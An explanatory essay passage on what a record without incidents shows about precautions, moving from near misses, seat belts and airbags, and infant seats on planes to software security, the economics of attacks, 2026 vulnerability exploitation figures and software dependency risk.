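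People can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open and operators temporarily misread the signals, but they stopped the problem before it became an accident. The plant's managers recorded the event and learned from it but told nobody outside the plant. A year and a half later, the same combination of a stuck valve and misread signals contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

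A fall in the number of reported near misses can be a bad sign. The business professor Peter Madsen studied two decades of uncrewed NASA flights, and BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that people were less likely to report near misses when NASA's safety climate was poor. A count of near misses therefore also depends on how likely each one is to be reported, and that likelihood may be lowest when the danger is greatest.

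Another criticism is that minor events may have different causes from disasters. Preventing cuts and falls at a refinery, for example, does little to prevent an explosion. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. A near miss is informative about a disaster only if it is a step that could lead to one, as O-ring erosion clearly was.

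### Seeing deviance only in hindsight

After a disaster, it is easy to find a rule that someone had relaxed. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, writes that both experts and laypeople can identify the precursors of famous accidents "with great retrovisual acuity". Vaughan makes a similar point about NASA, where the damage looked like a clear signal of danger only after the accidents.

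Studying only organizations that had accidents is a serious problem for the theory of normalization of deviance. Suppose 1,000 organizations relax a safety rule and ten later have an accident. Investigators who study those ten will find a relaxed rule every time, even though the other 990 relaxed it without harm. To learn whether relaxing the rule made accidents more likely, they would also need the accident rate among similar organizations that kept it. Some rules are stricter than necessary, and experience is one way people find that out.

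For decades, American regulations generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. The regulator began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for aircraft with sufficiently reliable engines, and twin-engine airliners now routinely cross oceans. As in fine-tuning, a good record led to a smaller safety margin. But the regulator also tracked engine shutdowns in flight, which are near misses for these aircraft, and it decided how many were too many before it extended the limit. For 180 minutes, the target was about one shutdown per 50,000 hours of engine operation. NASA, by contrast, revised its idea of acceptable damage after each flight that survived it.

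## Why are seat belts and airbags required when most trips end safely?

American regulators let twin-engine airliners fly further from an airport after they had built up a good safety record, but kept adding requirements for cars even though nearly every car trip ends safely. In 1978 the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that about one American car trip in 3.5 million killed an occupant, and about one in 100,000 caused an injury that disabled someone beyond the day of the crash. Few people wore seat belts then, so these are roughly the risks of travelling without one.

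At 800 trips a year, the American average, an unbelted driver had about an 85% chance of going twenty years without a disabling injury. A driver who points to twenty such years therefore has the record most unbelted drivers would have. That record is some evidence that the driver seldom crashes, but it isn't evidence about how well belts work, since it would be equally likely whether belts prevented every injury or none.

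At the same rates, a person who drives for fifty years, or 40,000 trips, has about a 1% chance of dying in a crash and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. Slovic and colleagues thought people went without belts because they considered one trip at a time. On each safe trip, people who skip the belt save a little effort and miss no tangible benefit.

People also tend to neglect unlikely losses, even very large ones. In an earlier farm management game run by the same researchers, players could insure against five hazards with equal expected losses, each for a $500 premium. When the hazard was a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980, 73% bought insurance. Only 33% did so when it was a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm.

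To test whether presenting risk over a lifetime would change people's attitudes to seat belts, the researchers gave 79 people, mostly students, either the risks per trip or the risks over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Four of the 41 people in the per-trip group (10%) expected to change their use of belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring belts or airbags was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. However, the per-trip group had also read that belts were unnecessary, and the lifetime group had read that they were important, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the numbers from that of the advice. It also measured what people intended to do, not what they later did.

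### Measuring what a belt does in a crash

Trips without a crash don't show whether seat belts work, so researchers have to study people who crashed. Simply comparing the death rates of belted and unbelted people would be misleading, because people who wear belts may also drive more slowly and have milder crashes.

In 1986 Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, published a way around this that uses two people in the same car. The passenger's fate serves as a measure of how severe the crash was. The figures here are invented:

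| Who wore a belt | Drivers killed | Front passengers killed | Driver deaths per passenger death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Driver only | 110 | 200 | 0.55 |

The passengers are unbelted whether or not the driver is belted. If the belted drivers had just had milder crashes, fewer of their passengers would have died too, and the ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths would have stayed near 1. It falls to 0.55, so the belt cuts the driver's risk of death by 45%.

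The method depends on knowing who wore a belt, but survivors can falsely say they did, which makes belts look more protective than they are. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, found that estimates of this kind rose suspiciously after states began to fine people for not wearing belts. The fines gave unbelted survivors a reason to lie. Kahane had to correct for this before the later data gave believable results.

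Another difficulty is that the national file of fatal crashes includes a crash only if somebody died. If a driver alone in a car hits a tree and survives, the crash is not in the file. Every such driver in the file is therefore dead, belted or not, and belts appear to make no difference. As with Eddington's fishing net, the method of collection excludes some of the relevant cases, here the drivers whom belts saved. Comparisons of death rates within the file have this problem, but Evans's ratio avoids it because it counts only deaths, and every death puts a crash in the file.

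Levitt and Porter (2001), in *Sample Selection In The Estimation Of Air Bag And Seat Belt Effectiveness*, avoided undercounting survivors by studying only crashes in which someone in a different vehicle died. These crashes are in the data whether or not the driver being studied survived. The study found seat belts more effective than earlier studies had, and airbags less effective.

*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), from the regulator NHTSA, reports that a lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45% in a car and 60% in a light truck, such as a pickup or van. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) reports a smaller effect for airbags, which reduce drivers' deaths by 31% when the impact is straight from the front and by 11% across all crashes. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between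 1987 and 2017, and that belts saved nearly 15,000 in 2017 alone.

### When a precaution pays

These estimates make it possible to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost without waiting for an accident. A precaution pays if

cost per use < chance of a test occasion × reduction in the chance of harm × loss

For a belt, take the test occasion to be a crash that would kill an unbelted person. Using the 1978 figure, the chance of one on any trip is 1 in 3.5 million, and the belt reduces the chance of death in it by 45%. For the loss, take $13 million, which is close to the value that the US Department of Transportation has recently placed on preventing one death. The benefit per trip is then

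1/3,500,000 × 0.45 × $13,000,000 ≈ $1.67

Preventing disabling injuries adds about 25 cents to the value of wearing a belt on each trip, if a belt prevents half of them and each costs $50,000. Fastening the belt takes perhaps five seconds, which is worth 4 cents at $30 an hour. American deaths per mile have fallen by nearly two-thirds since the 1970s, but even with a third of the danger, the belt would still be worth more than 60 cents a trip. Someone would have to find belts very uncomfortable for wearing one not to be worthwhile.

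The calculation also works without putting a price on life. Buckling up for five seconds on each of 40,000 trips takes about 56 hours and lowers the lifetime chance of dying in a crash by about half a percentage point. If such a death takes away 40 years of life on average, that reduction saves about 75 days. Considering a lifetime instead of a single trip multiplies the time spent and the time saved by the same number, so it doesn't change whether buckling up is worthwhile, though it may make the answer easier to see.

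A clean record can help estimate only one of the three factors, the chance of a test occasion. How much the precaution would help and how much there is to lose have to be estimated from other evidence. The rule can also justify leaving a precaution out, because the right-hand side is smaller than the cost if the test occasion is rare enough or the precaution is expensive or ineffective enough.

The case for requiring airbags is weaker than the case for requiring belts, because airbags add hundreds of dollars to the price of a car and help in fewer crashes. Levitt and Porter estimated the cost per life saved at about $30,000 for belts and $1.8 million for airbags. Both were below the roughly $3 million that the Department of Transportation then used as the value of saving a life.

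The benefits of wearing a seat belt do not fully justify requiring one by law, because an adult who goes without mostly risks their own life. New Hampshire still leaves the choice to adults. Supporters of a mandate argue that other people pay some of the medical bills, that an unbelted body can injure others in the car, and that the burden is tiny. They also rely on the finding that people neglect small risks. Slovic and colleagues granted "an element of rationality" in ignoring such a remote danger, since nobody can worry about everything, and for the same reason they doubted that persuasion would be enough.

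### Requiring protection on uncertain evidence

The first federal rule, in 1967, only required manufacturers to install belts. When most people left them unfastened, the government turned to "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant. These were airbags and automatic belts, which are attached to the door and wrap around the occupant when the door closes. As an interim measure, manufacturers could fit belts with an interlock that stopped the car from starting until the occupants had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring it.

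The rule on passive restraints then changed from one administration to the next. One Secretary of Transportation suspended it in 1976 because he expected public resistance, his successor reinstated it in 1977, and NHTSA cancelled it in 1981 before it had taken effect. By then manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and most of these belts could be detached and left that way. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict even a five percentage point rise in belt use, and that the benefit was too uncertain to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

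Insurance companies sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court. Justice White's majority opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags. The agency still thought airbags worked, so a defect in one type of belt did not justify abandoning both technologies.

The justices split five to four over the detachable belts, the part of the decision that bears most directly on missing evidence. In surveys of cars that already had automatic belts, people used them more than twice as often as ordinary belts. But those cars also had interlocks, and their buyers were not typical, so NHTSA declined to apply the result to everyone. White accepted this as a reasonable expert judgment, but it meant only that nobody had reliable experience of belt use going up, which was not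 evidence that use would stay the same.

White thought there was good reason to expect belt use to increase. Someone who occasionally wears an ordinary belt has to fasten it again on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts at least occasionally, and NHTSA had not explained why inertia would not lead these people to leave the new belts attached.

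The Court said that an agency may decline to issue a safety rule because it is unsure the rule will work, and may cancel one because of serious uncertainty, if the record supports that decision and the agency explains it. But the agency can't "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty.'" It must connect its evidence to its choice, and must generally explain why it is acting before looking for more evidence. Justice Rehnquist and the three other dissenters thought NHTSA had met this standard for detachable belts. In their view, the agency had expected a small increase in use and reasonably judged that the increase was not worth the money.

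Both sides in the case accepted that seat belts save lives when worn, but they disagreed about how many people would wear them. Nobody argued that cars need no protection because most trips end safely.

In 1984 the government issued a new rule phasing in automatic protection for all new cars between the 1987 and 1990 model years, and New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts. Only 14% of drivers wore belts in 1983, but 84% of people did by 2009, when 49 states had belt laws. In 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats in cars built from September 1997 and light trucks built from September 1998.

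### The children airbags killed

A precaution's own safety may also be in question, and its record can be too short to settle the matter. General Motors put about 11,000 cars with airbags on the road in the 1970s. *Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977) reports that by early 1977 these cars had covered over 400 million miles, still too few for statistically valid conclusions about the airbags' benefits. At the American death rate of the time, about 13 deaths would be expected over that distance, far too few to detect a reduction of 11%.

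Detecting a rare harm to one group of passengers would have taken many more miles than the 1970s fleet drove. Airbags killed two people in those cars, and the warning came from the death of one of them, an unbelted child who slid forward when the driver braked.

Passenger airbags returned in small numbers with the 1989 models. According to NHTSA's *The Safety Problem* (1996), about 692,000 vehicles from the 1989 to 1992 model years had them. By the end of 1992, those vehicles had accumulated roughly a million vehicle-years without an airbag killing a child. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three deaths per million vehicle-years. If all of the country's roughly 200 million cars and light trucks had passenger airbags, that bound would allow up to 600 child deaths a year.

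The true rate was lower than that but still alarming. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) reports that the rate was highest for 1995 models, whose passenger airbags killed about 0.54 children per million vehicle-years. Even at that rate, there would be a 58% chance of seeing no child deaths in a million vehicle-years. Most of those vehicle-years also provided no test of the danger to children, since a child had to be in the front seat, close to the airbag, in a crash that set it off.

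An airbag has to be in place before the occupant's head reaches the dashboard, so it inflates very fast, and its force is greatest as it bursts out of its cover. A person sitting well back hits it after it has filled. An unbelted child thrown forward by braking can be against the cover when it opens, and an infant in a rear-facing front seat is already close to it. Most of the children killed by airbags died in slow crashes that they would probably have survived without one. The standard added to the danger because it was written mainly to protect unbelted people, who were the great majority in 1984, and stopping an unbelted adult takes a powerful airbag.

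NHTSA warned parents about rear-facing seats in 1991, two years before it confirmed the first death of a child. Knowing how airbags worked was enough to raise the concern, without any record of deaths. Other children got less attention. In lawsuit testimony quoted by Orlando Weekly, a Chrysler witness agreed that the warnings in the manuals for its 1994 and 1995 minivans had not focused on children, except infants in rear-facing seats.

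By November 1996, passenger airbags had saved an estimated 164 passengers and killed 31 children and one adult. They were well worth having overall, but most of the people they saved were adults, and the overall benefit obscured that children were worse off. NHTSA projected that if every vehicle had such airbags and nothing else changed, they would save 714 passengers aged 13 and over each year and kill 128 younger children.

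The regulator kept airbags and acted to reduce their risks without waiting for a better design. It required new warning labels, allowed some owners to have on-off switches fitted, and let manufacturers reduce the force of inflation. A national campaign told parents to put children in the back. The share of parents who thought the front seat of a car with a passenger airbag was safe for children aged eight or under fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% by 2002.

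Differences between age groups suggest that moving children to the back seat helped. In crash data from three states, the proportion of children up to age three riding in front fell from 26% to 8% between 1995 and 2001, and NHTSA found that airbag deaths in that age group fell by about two-thirds. Among children aged 8 to 12, the proportion in front barely changed, from 39% to 35%, and deaths fell only a little. The new airbags helped too. During the cars' first 27 months on the road, the rate of airbag deaths in 1998 models was about a third of that in 1996 and 1997 models, although some of that improvement came from changes in behaviour.

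In 2000 NHTSA required "advanced" airbags, which either detect a child and stay off or inflate gently enough to be safe at close range. It had to choose a speed for the crash test with unbelted dummies. A faster test might save more unbelted adults but could push manufacturers back towards more forceful airbags. NHTSA admitted it did not know which speed was better. It chose the lower one because that involved the least uncertainty for the people who had been most at risk, and it planned several years of research before a final decision. This approach was much closer to what the Supreme Court had asked for than its 1981 cancellation was.

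Airbags killed 32 children in 1998, the peak year, and one in 2008. By the start of 2009, they had killed a confirmed 191 children and 105 adults and saved an estimated 28,244 people. Of the 184 children killed by passenger airbags, 162 were in vehicles from before the 1998 model year, when manufacturers began to redesign the airbags.

### Do drivers take back the benefit?

The decision rule assumes that a precaution leaves the chance of a crash unchanged. The economist Sam Peltzman disputed this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), arguing that a driver who feels safer may go faster or pay less attention, which offsets the extra protection. Engineers had estimated that deaths would be 20% higher without the safety devices the government had required since the 1960s. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the rules, projected it forward, and found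 that actual death rates were about as high as projected. He concluded that drivers had cancelled out almost all of the benefit. Some of his data also suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians were dying.

The idea that belted drivers may drive less carefully is sensible, and NHTSA's *Amendment to FMVSS No. 208, Passenger Car Front Seat Occupant Protection* (1984) devotes a section to it. If a belt cuts the risk of death in a crash by 45%, a belted driver would need to have 82% more serious crashes to be no safer than before (since 1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.82). A smaller change in driving would leave the driver better off, although any increase in crashes would still endanger pedestrians and cyclists, whom the belt does not protect.

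Peltzman inferred how people drove indirectly, from the gap between projected and actual deaths. A model that projected too few deaths would have produced the same result. He also studied a period when most cars had seat belts but most people didn't wear them.

Adrian Lund and Paul Zador observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after it made seat belts compulsory in 1982, and compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. They looked at speeds, following distances and behaviour at junctions, and found no sign that the newly belted drivers took more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used data on actual belt use in each American state. They found that greater use reduced total deaths, and they found no significant evidence of more careless driving. But the number of lives saved was well below NHTSA's estimate, perhaps partly because the last people to start wearing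 belts differ from those who wear them willingly.

Some drivers do seem to take more risks when they wear seat belts. In the Netherlands, Wiel Janssen asked people who did not usually wear belts to start, and over the following year they drove somewhat faster. The evidence as a whole is against the idea that such changes cancel all of the belts' safety benefit, but they may cancel some of it. In the decision rule, that would make the reduction in harm smaller than crash tests suggest. Since the benefit is $1.67 and the cost is 4 cents, the benefit would still exceed the cost even if much of it were lost.

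### Infants on planes

American airlines let a child under two travel free on a parent's lap, without a restraint. A parent can't hold on to a child in a crash or severe turbulence, and an infant died this way when United Airlines Flight 232 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. Safety campaigners and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, asked the Federal Aviation Administration to require a child seat for every infant, but it declined in 2005.

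The main reason for not requiring infants to have their own seats on planes was that parents would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead. Driving is much more dangerous per mile than flying, so a rule meant to protect infants could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) estimated that requiring child seats on American flights would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. If more than about 5% to 10% of families switched to driving, the additional road deaths would exceed the deaths prevented in the air. Even if nobody switched, every dollar that the rule added to a family's round trip would add $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. At $200 a trip, preventing one death would cost nearly $1.3 billion. To keep that cost below the $13 million used for the belt calculation, the rule could add only about two dollars to a family's round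 trip.

The low number of deaths among infants carried on laps gives a sound estimate of how many a rule could prevent, because airliners make millions of flights a year, investigators examine every fatal crash, and an infant's death would be noticed. One driver's twenty-year record is too small to support such an estimate. The FAA advises parents to buy a seat for their infant and did not argue that lap travel was safe. It compared the harm that seats would prevent with what they would cost and with what families would do instead.

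The Safety Board continues to press for a requirement and disputes how many families would drive instead of fly. Many would not, since a trip across the country by car takes days. But having fewer families drive would not lower the $1.3 billion estimate, which is already calculated as if every family still flies. A cheaper way to protect infants would change the result more. If airlines let parents use a child seat in any empty place at no charge, some of the same deaths could be prevented for almost nothing, and the policy would give no family a reason to drive.

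## Does the comparison with seat belts hold when the danger is an attacker?

People often cite the history of car safety to argue for safer software. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a campaign called Secure by Design, which urges software companies to build protection into their products instead of leaving customers to add it. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, described the present as the "before seat belts" era of software in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*. She argued that Americans once blamed drivers for deaths that better-designed cars would have prevented, and that people now blame users for failing to install updates when the fault lies in the product. In *From Maybe-Secure to Responsible Security*, the think tank CSIS compared security updates to airbags mailed to car owners after the car arrives, for them to install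 themselves.

CISA wants the same for AI. Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, argue that AI is a type of software and should be secure out of the box, with little or no extra configuration or cost. They add that an attacker may be able to change a model's output by breaking into the ordinary software around it, without having to fool the model.

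The campaign relied on a voluntary pledge, which more than 250 companies signed. Its former heads, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, have since left the agency and started their own organization (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). Easterly wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that the United States still had no enforceable minimum standard for software security. The situation is therefore roughly the same as it was for seat belts before the law required them, when Slovic and colleagues doubted that persuasion would be enough.

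One can also use the comparison to answer a company that sees no need for more protection after years without a break-in. Like an unbelted driver who has not yet crashed, the company may just not have been attacked yet.

### Crashes do not adapt

Venture in Security's *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common* sets out the main objections to the comparison. The physics of a car crash stays the same every year, whereas attackers try one method after another and look for gaps in whatever protection they meet. A new security control often prompts them to look for another way in, but wearing a seat belt doesn't create a new kind of crash.

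The essay also recounts a remark by Dug Song, who founded the security company Duo Security, that planes rarely crash the same way more than once or twice because investigators work out what failed and manufacturers change the design, whereas companies suffer the same kind of breach again and again. This is partly because air crash investigators publish what they find, while a breached company may tell outsiders very little. That secrecy also makes it hard to produce a figure for break-ins as reliable as the death rate for car trips.

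Some of the essay's other objections are weaker. It says belts and airbags work the same way every time, while a security tool depends on how each company sets it up. But early passenger airbags killed children even as they saved adults, and automatic belts worked only if people left them attached. The essay also warns that one flaw in a product used by thousands of companies exposes them all, as if 1,000 cars crashed on the same day because of their belts. That danger is real, but it also exists for cars that share software. Most breaches are more of a nuisance than a tragedy, but the decision rule for precautions already includes the size of the loss.

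Adaptation is a harder objection to answer. Drivers may offset some of a seat belt's benefit by driving less carefully, but attackers are trying to defeat the precaution completely. The decision rule also requires the probability of a test occasion, and when the danger is an attacker, that probability can depend on the precaution itself, on what other people do, and on how much there is to steal.

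### Why most people escape harm

The best case for trusting a clean record in security starts from the observation that many people neglect even basic precautions online, yet most come to no visible harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, point out that this is hard to explain if each person is only as safe as their weakest defence.

They answer that someone who attacks millions of people at once needs the attack to make money on average, so it isn't enough for it to work on some of them. A dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the information is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that each name costs $1 to find and one in 10,000 opens an account with $1,000 in it. The attacker would spend $1 million to steal $100,000.

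A dog's name is a bad password, but someone who uses one may never have any trouble. The lack of incidents is no evidence that the password is strong, but it does reflect a real obstacle for attackers. While that obstacle lasts, the user can reasonably expect next year to be similar.

Waiting for an attack before paying for protection can be sensible. *The Iterated Weakest Link* models a defender who faces many possible threats, is uncertain about them, and can pay to block each one. Blocking them all in advance may cost more than letting an attack succeed and then fixing the weakness the attacker used. Waiting works only if the defender notices the attack and can afford the loss.

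### Advice that experience cannot refute

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, later made a broader complaint about how experts justify security measures. His paper *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) is about claims of the form "if you don't do X, you are not secure". A break-in can show that a defence was too weak, but no observation can show that it was strong enough, because the break-in may still be to come. So no experience can refute the claim that X is necessary. Herley has used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. By his own argument, even that doesn't refute the claim that an attacker will eventually guess it.

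The milder claim that X *improves* security is almost as hard to test. If people who do X suffer as many break-ins as people who don't, its supporters can reply that X is a second line of defence that matters only when the first fails, that attackers are using an easier route for now, or that the attack is too rare for a difference to show. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, someone who watched three million users for a year would have a 5% chance of seeing no victims.

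Any of these replies may be true. But anyone who always accepts them will never find a reason to drop a measure, so the list of advice will grow with each new attack. Herley's example is the rule that every account needs its own strong password. Someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, including which password goes with which account, which is equivalent to memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi. A password manager, which stores passwords, removes most of this burden, but people who followed the advice without one were putting in a lot of effort for a benefit that nobody had measured.

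Herley's standard is strict because he asks what could prove a claim wrong. Fifteen years without an incident can't do that, but they are some evidence against a claim that such passwords usually fail within a year or two. He also suggests making security claims testable by stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. The case for seat belts already does this, because it is a claim about what happens *in a crash*, and Evans's data could have refuted it. A company can make a similar claim about an AI agent, such as "This filter stops nine out of ten planted instructions of this type," and test it by planting some.

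### How many flaws do attackers use?

Figures on software flaws seem to support the relaxed view. A public catalogue lists newly discovered flaws under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers have used. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023.

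By mid-November, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 flaws published in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the share used by attackers was still about 1.4%. AI tools are behind much of the increase in published flaws, but the flaws they find don't seem to be unusually dangerous. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%.

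A company that hurried to fix every flaw would therefore spend nearly all its effort on flaws with no known attacks. This is a strong reason to set priorities, but it doesn't show that a flaw is safe to leave unfixed.

The 1.4% is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers will ever use. As Garrity notes, attackers often start using a flaw months or even years after its publication, so some of the 495 were published in earlier years, and some of this year's flaws will be used later. The number of published flaws has also grown for reasons unrelated to attackers. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that some have been adding old records. The website Zero Day Clock tracks both counts but does not divide one by the other, for similar reasons.

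The number of exploited flaws can also rise while their share of all published flaws falls. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Such lists miss some attacks. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable computers as decoys, and on these it saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

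Most companies' software also has many flaws. If a company's software has 200, each with an independent 1.4% chance of being used by attackers, there is a 94% chance that attackers somewhere are using at least one.

CISA now asks government agencies to prioritize which flaws they fix first, under a June 2026 directive that Cornelißen describes. The deadline for fixing a flaw depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Most of these factors concern how much effort an attack would take and what the attacker would gain.

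### When an attack starts to pay

A simple model shows why those costs and gains matter so much for a clean record. Suppose an attack on the users of some program costs $50,000 to develop and 5 cents for each user targeted. It works on one user in 1,000 and earns the attacker $100 each time. All these figures are invented. On average, each target brings in 10 cents and costs 5, which leaves 5 cents towards the $50,000. The number of targets at which the attack breaks even is

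development cost ÷ (success rate × gain − cost per target)

= $50,000 ÷ ($0.10 − $0.05) = 1,000,000

If the program has 900,000 users, the attacker would lose $5,000 by attacking and so has no reason to start. If it has 1.1 million, the attacker would make $5,000, and about 1,100 people would become victims even though no one had changed how they use the program.

The rule of three, applied to a year with 900,000 users and no incidents, gives an upper bound of one incident per 300,000 users, or fewer than four victims among 1.1 million. The bound is wrong by a factor of 300 because the rule assumes a constant rate, and here the rate jumps from zero to one in 1,000 once the attack becomes profitable. We also can't learn anything about the program's defences from the year without incidents, because a program that was impossible to break into would have had the same record.

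The table shows how the break-even point moves when one figure changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Users needed for the attack to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| Cost per target falls to 1 cent | 556,000 |
| Development cost falls to $5,000 | 100,000 |
| Gain per success rises to $200 | 333,000 |
| Gain per success rises to $1,000 | 53,000 |
| Success rate falls to 0.06% | 5,000,000 |
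| Success rate falls to 0.05% | never breaks even |

Cheaper attacks lower the threshold, but how far it can fall depends on which cost drops. Even if targeting each user became free, the attacker would still need 500,000 of them. There is no such minimum when the development cost falls, which can happen overnight if someone publishes working attack code. Cornelißen cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that, where demonstration code was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release. AI may be lowering the development cost as well. In *Google*, Greig (2026) reports that the company's researchers think attackers may be using AI to work out from published fixes how to exploit systems that haven't installed them.

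Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, argues that when the cost of attacking falls a thousandfold, making many attempts matters more than choosing targets. In the model, a thousandfold fall in the development cost lowers the threshold to 1,000 users, so very few programs would be too obscure to attack. But AI also makes it cheaper to find and fix flaws, and Garrity thinks that so far it is more likely to help defenders. In the first half of 2026, attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as before, even though far more flaws were available.

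Wider adoption of a program brings its users closer to the threshold for becoming a target, even though the threshold itself stays the same. A company can cross it without changing anything, because 200,000 strangers have installed the same program. Systems for running websites, such as WordPress and its add-ons, accounted for a third of the flaws added to VulnCheck's list in early 2026.

Richer targets lower the threshold sharply because the gain rises while the cost per target stays the same. Doubling the gain cuts the threshold to a third. Attackers can also concentrate on a few valuable victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that someone who puts effort into each victim can reach far fewer people, and so needs victims who are visibly richer than average. An attacker who spends $50 on each target, succeeds with one in 20 and takes $10,000 each time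 would recover the $50,000 after about 110 targets. A developer who has used an agent on hobby projects for two years without incident and then connects it to a company's payments may have become one of these valuable targets. Those two years are weak evidence that the new use is safe.

Real thresholds are less sharp than this. Attackers have different costs, can only guess at their chances of success, and will ignore an attack that earns $5,000 if another would earn more. Spies and saboteurs don't need to make a profit. The number of incidents may therefore rise over months instead of jumping, and a few may occur well below the break-even point, which would give some warning.

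### What carries over from cars

The comparison holds up well in that both kinds of protection are rarely put to a real test. People learn as little about a computer's defenses when nobody attacks it as they do about a seat belt when the car doesn't crash, so they have to learn from attacks on others or from attacks they stage themselves.

The argument for cheap protection also applies to attackers, and protection can do even more against them than against crashes. A belt that halves the risk of dying in a crash halves the deaths. In the model, a protection that halves the attacker's success rate makes the attack unprofitable however many users there are, so a profit-seeking attacker stops, at least until they find another method. The same happens if half the users adopt a perfect protection and the attacker can't tell which half. The unprotected users are then safe too, whereas an unbelted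 driver isn't protected by other people's belts. A user deciding alone has little reason to consider this benefit to others, which strengthens the case for building protection into the product.

But the protection has to be cheap. Suppose an attack would hit one user in a thousand and cost each victim $200. Even if the attack is certain to come, a user's expected loss is only 20 cents. Advice that takes a minute to follow uses 50 cents' worth of time at $30 an hour, so it isn't worth following for this attack alone. But if the manufacturer can block the attack for $50,000, that is 5 cents for each of a million users, which is worth spending if the chance that someone would otherwise launch the attack is more than one in four. So Herley can be right that much of the advice given to users wastes their time, and Easterly can also be right that manufacturers should do more.

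Road death rates change slowly enough that a driver can rely on last year's figure, but the rate of an attack can go from almost nothing to one user in 1,000 within days of someone publishing the code for it. A company estimating its chance of being attacked next year therefore has to look beyond its own past incidents and consider how many others use the same software, whether a working attack is in circulation, and how much its systems would now be worth to a thief.

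## What do years of trouble-free use show about a software dependency?

A company may not know which software it shares with others, because most programs contain a lot of code that their developers never chose. A developer who adds a package (a unit of code published for others to use) also gets the packages it relies on, the packages those rely on, and so on. *Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?* gives an example in which 20 direct dependencies bring in 161 indirect ones. The developer has to trust all 181 equally, because a flaw in a package five steps away can do as much harm as a flaw in one they picked.

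In *Our Software Dependency Problem* (2019), Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on dependencies at Google, gives the example of a package that consists of one eight-line function. Almost a thousand packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, listed it as a dependency, but about 30% of npm's 750,000 packages relied on it at least indirectly. Publishing eight lines of code only became worthwhile once tools could download and install packages automatically.

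Developers used to buy software from companies they knew and could sue. Free packages replaced much of it, but the early ones were large projects with reputations to protect. Newer tools made installing a package almost effortless, while checking one still takes as much work as before. Cox thinks people accept code from strangers because it is easy, it seems to work, everyone else does it, and it feels like a continuation of what they have always done. He admits to inspecting only some of his own dependencies, and writes that most of the time the whole decision is "let's see what happens". If nothing happens for a few years, the package's clean record then looks like a reason for having accepted it.

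Years of trouble-free use have to be weighed against two separate risks. The package may always have contained a mistake that ordinary use has never triggered, and somebody may deliberately add harmful code, usually in a new release.

### Flaws that ordinary use never triggers

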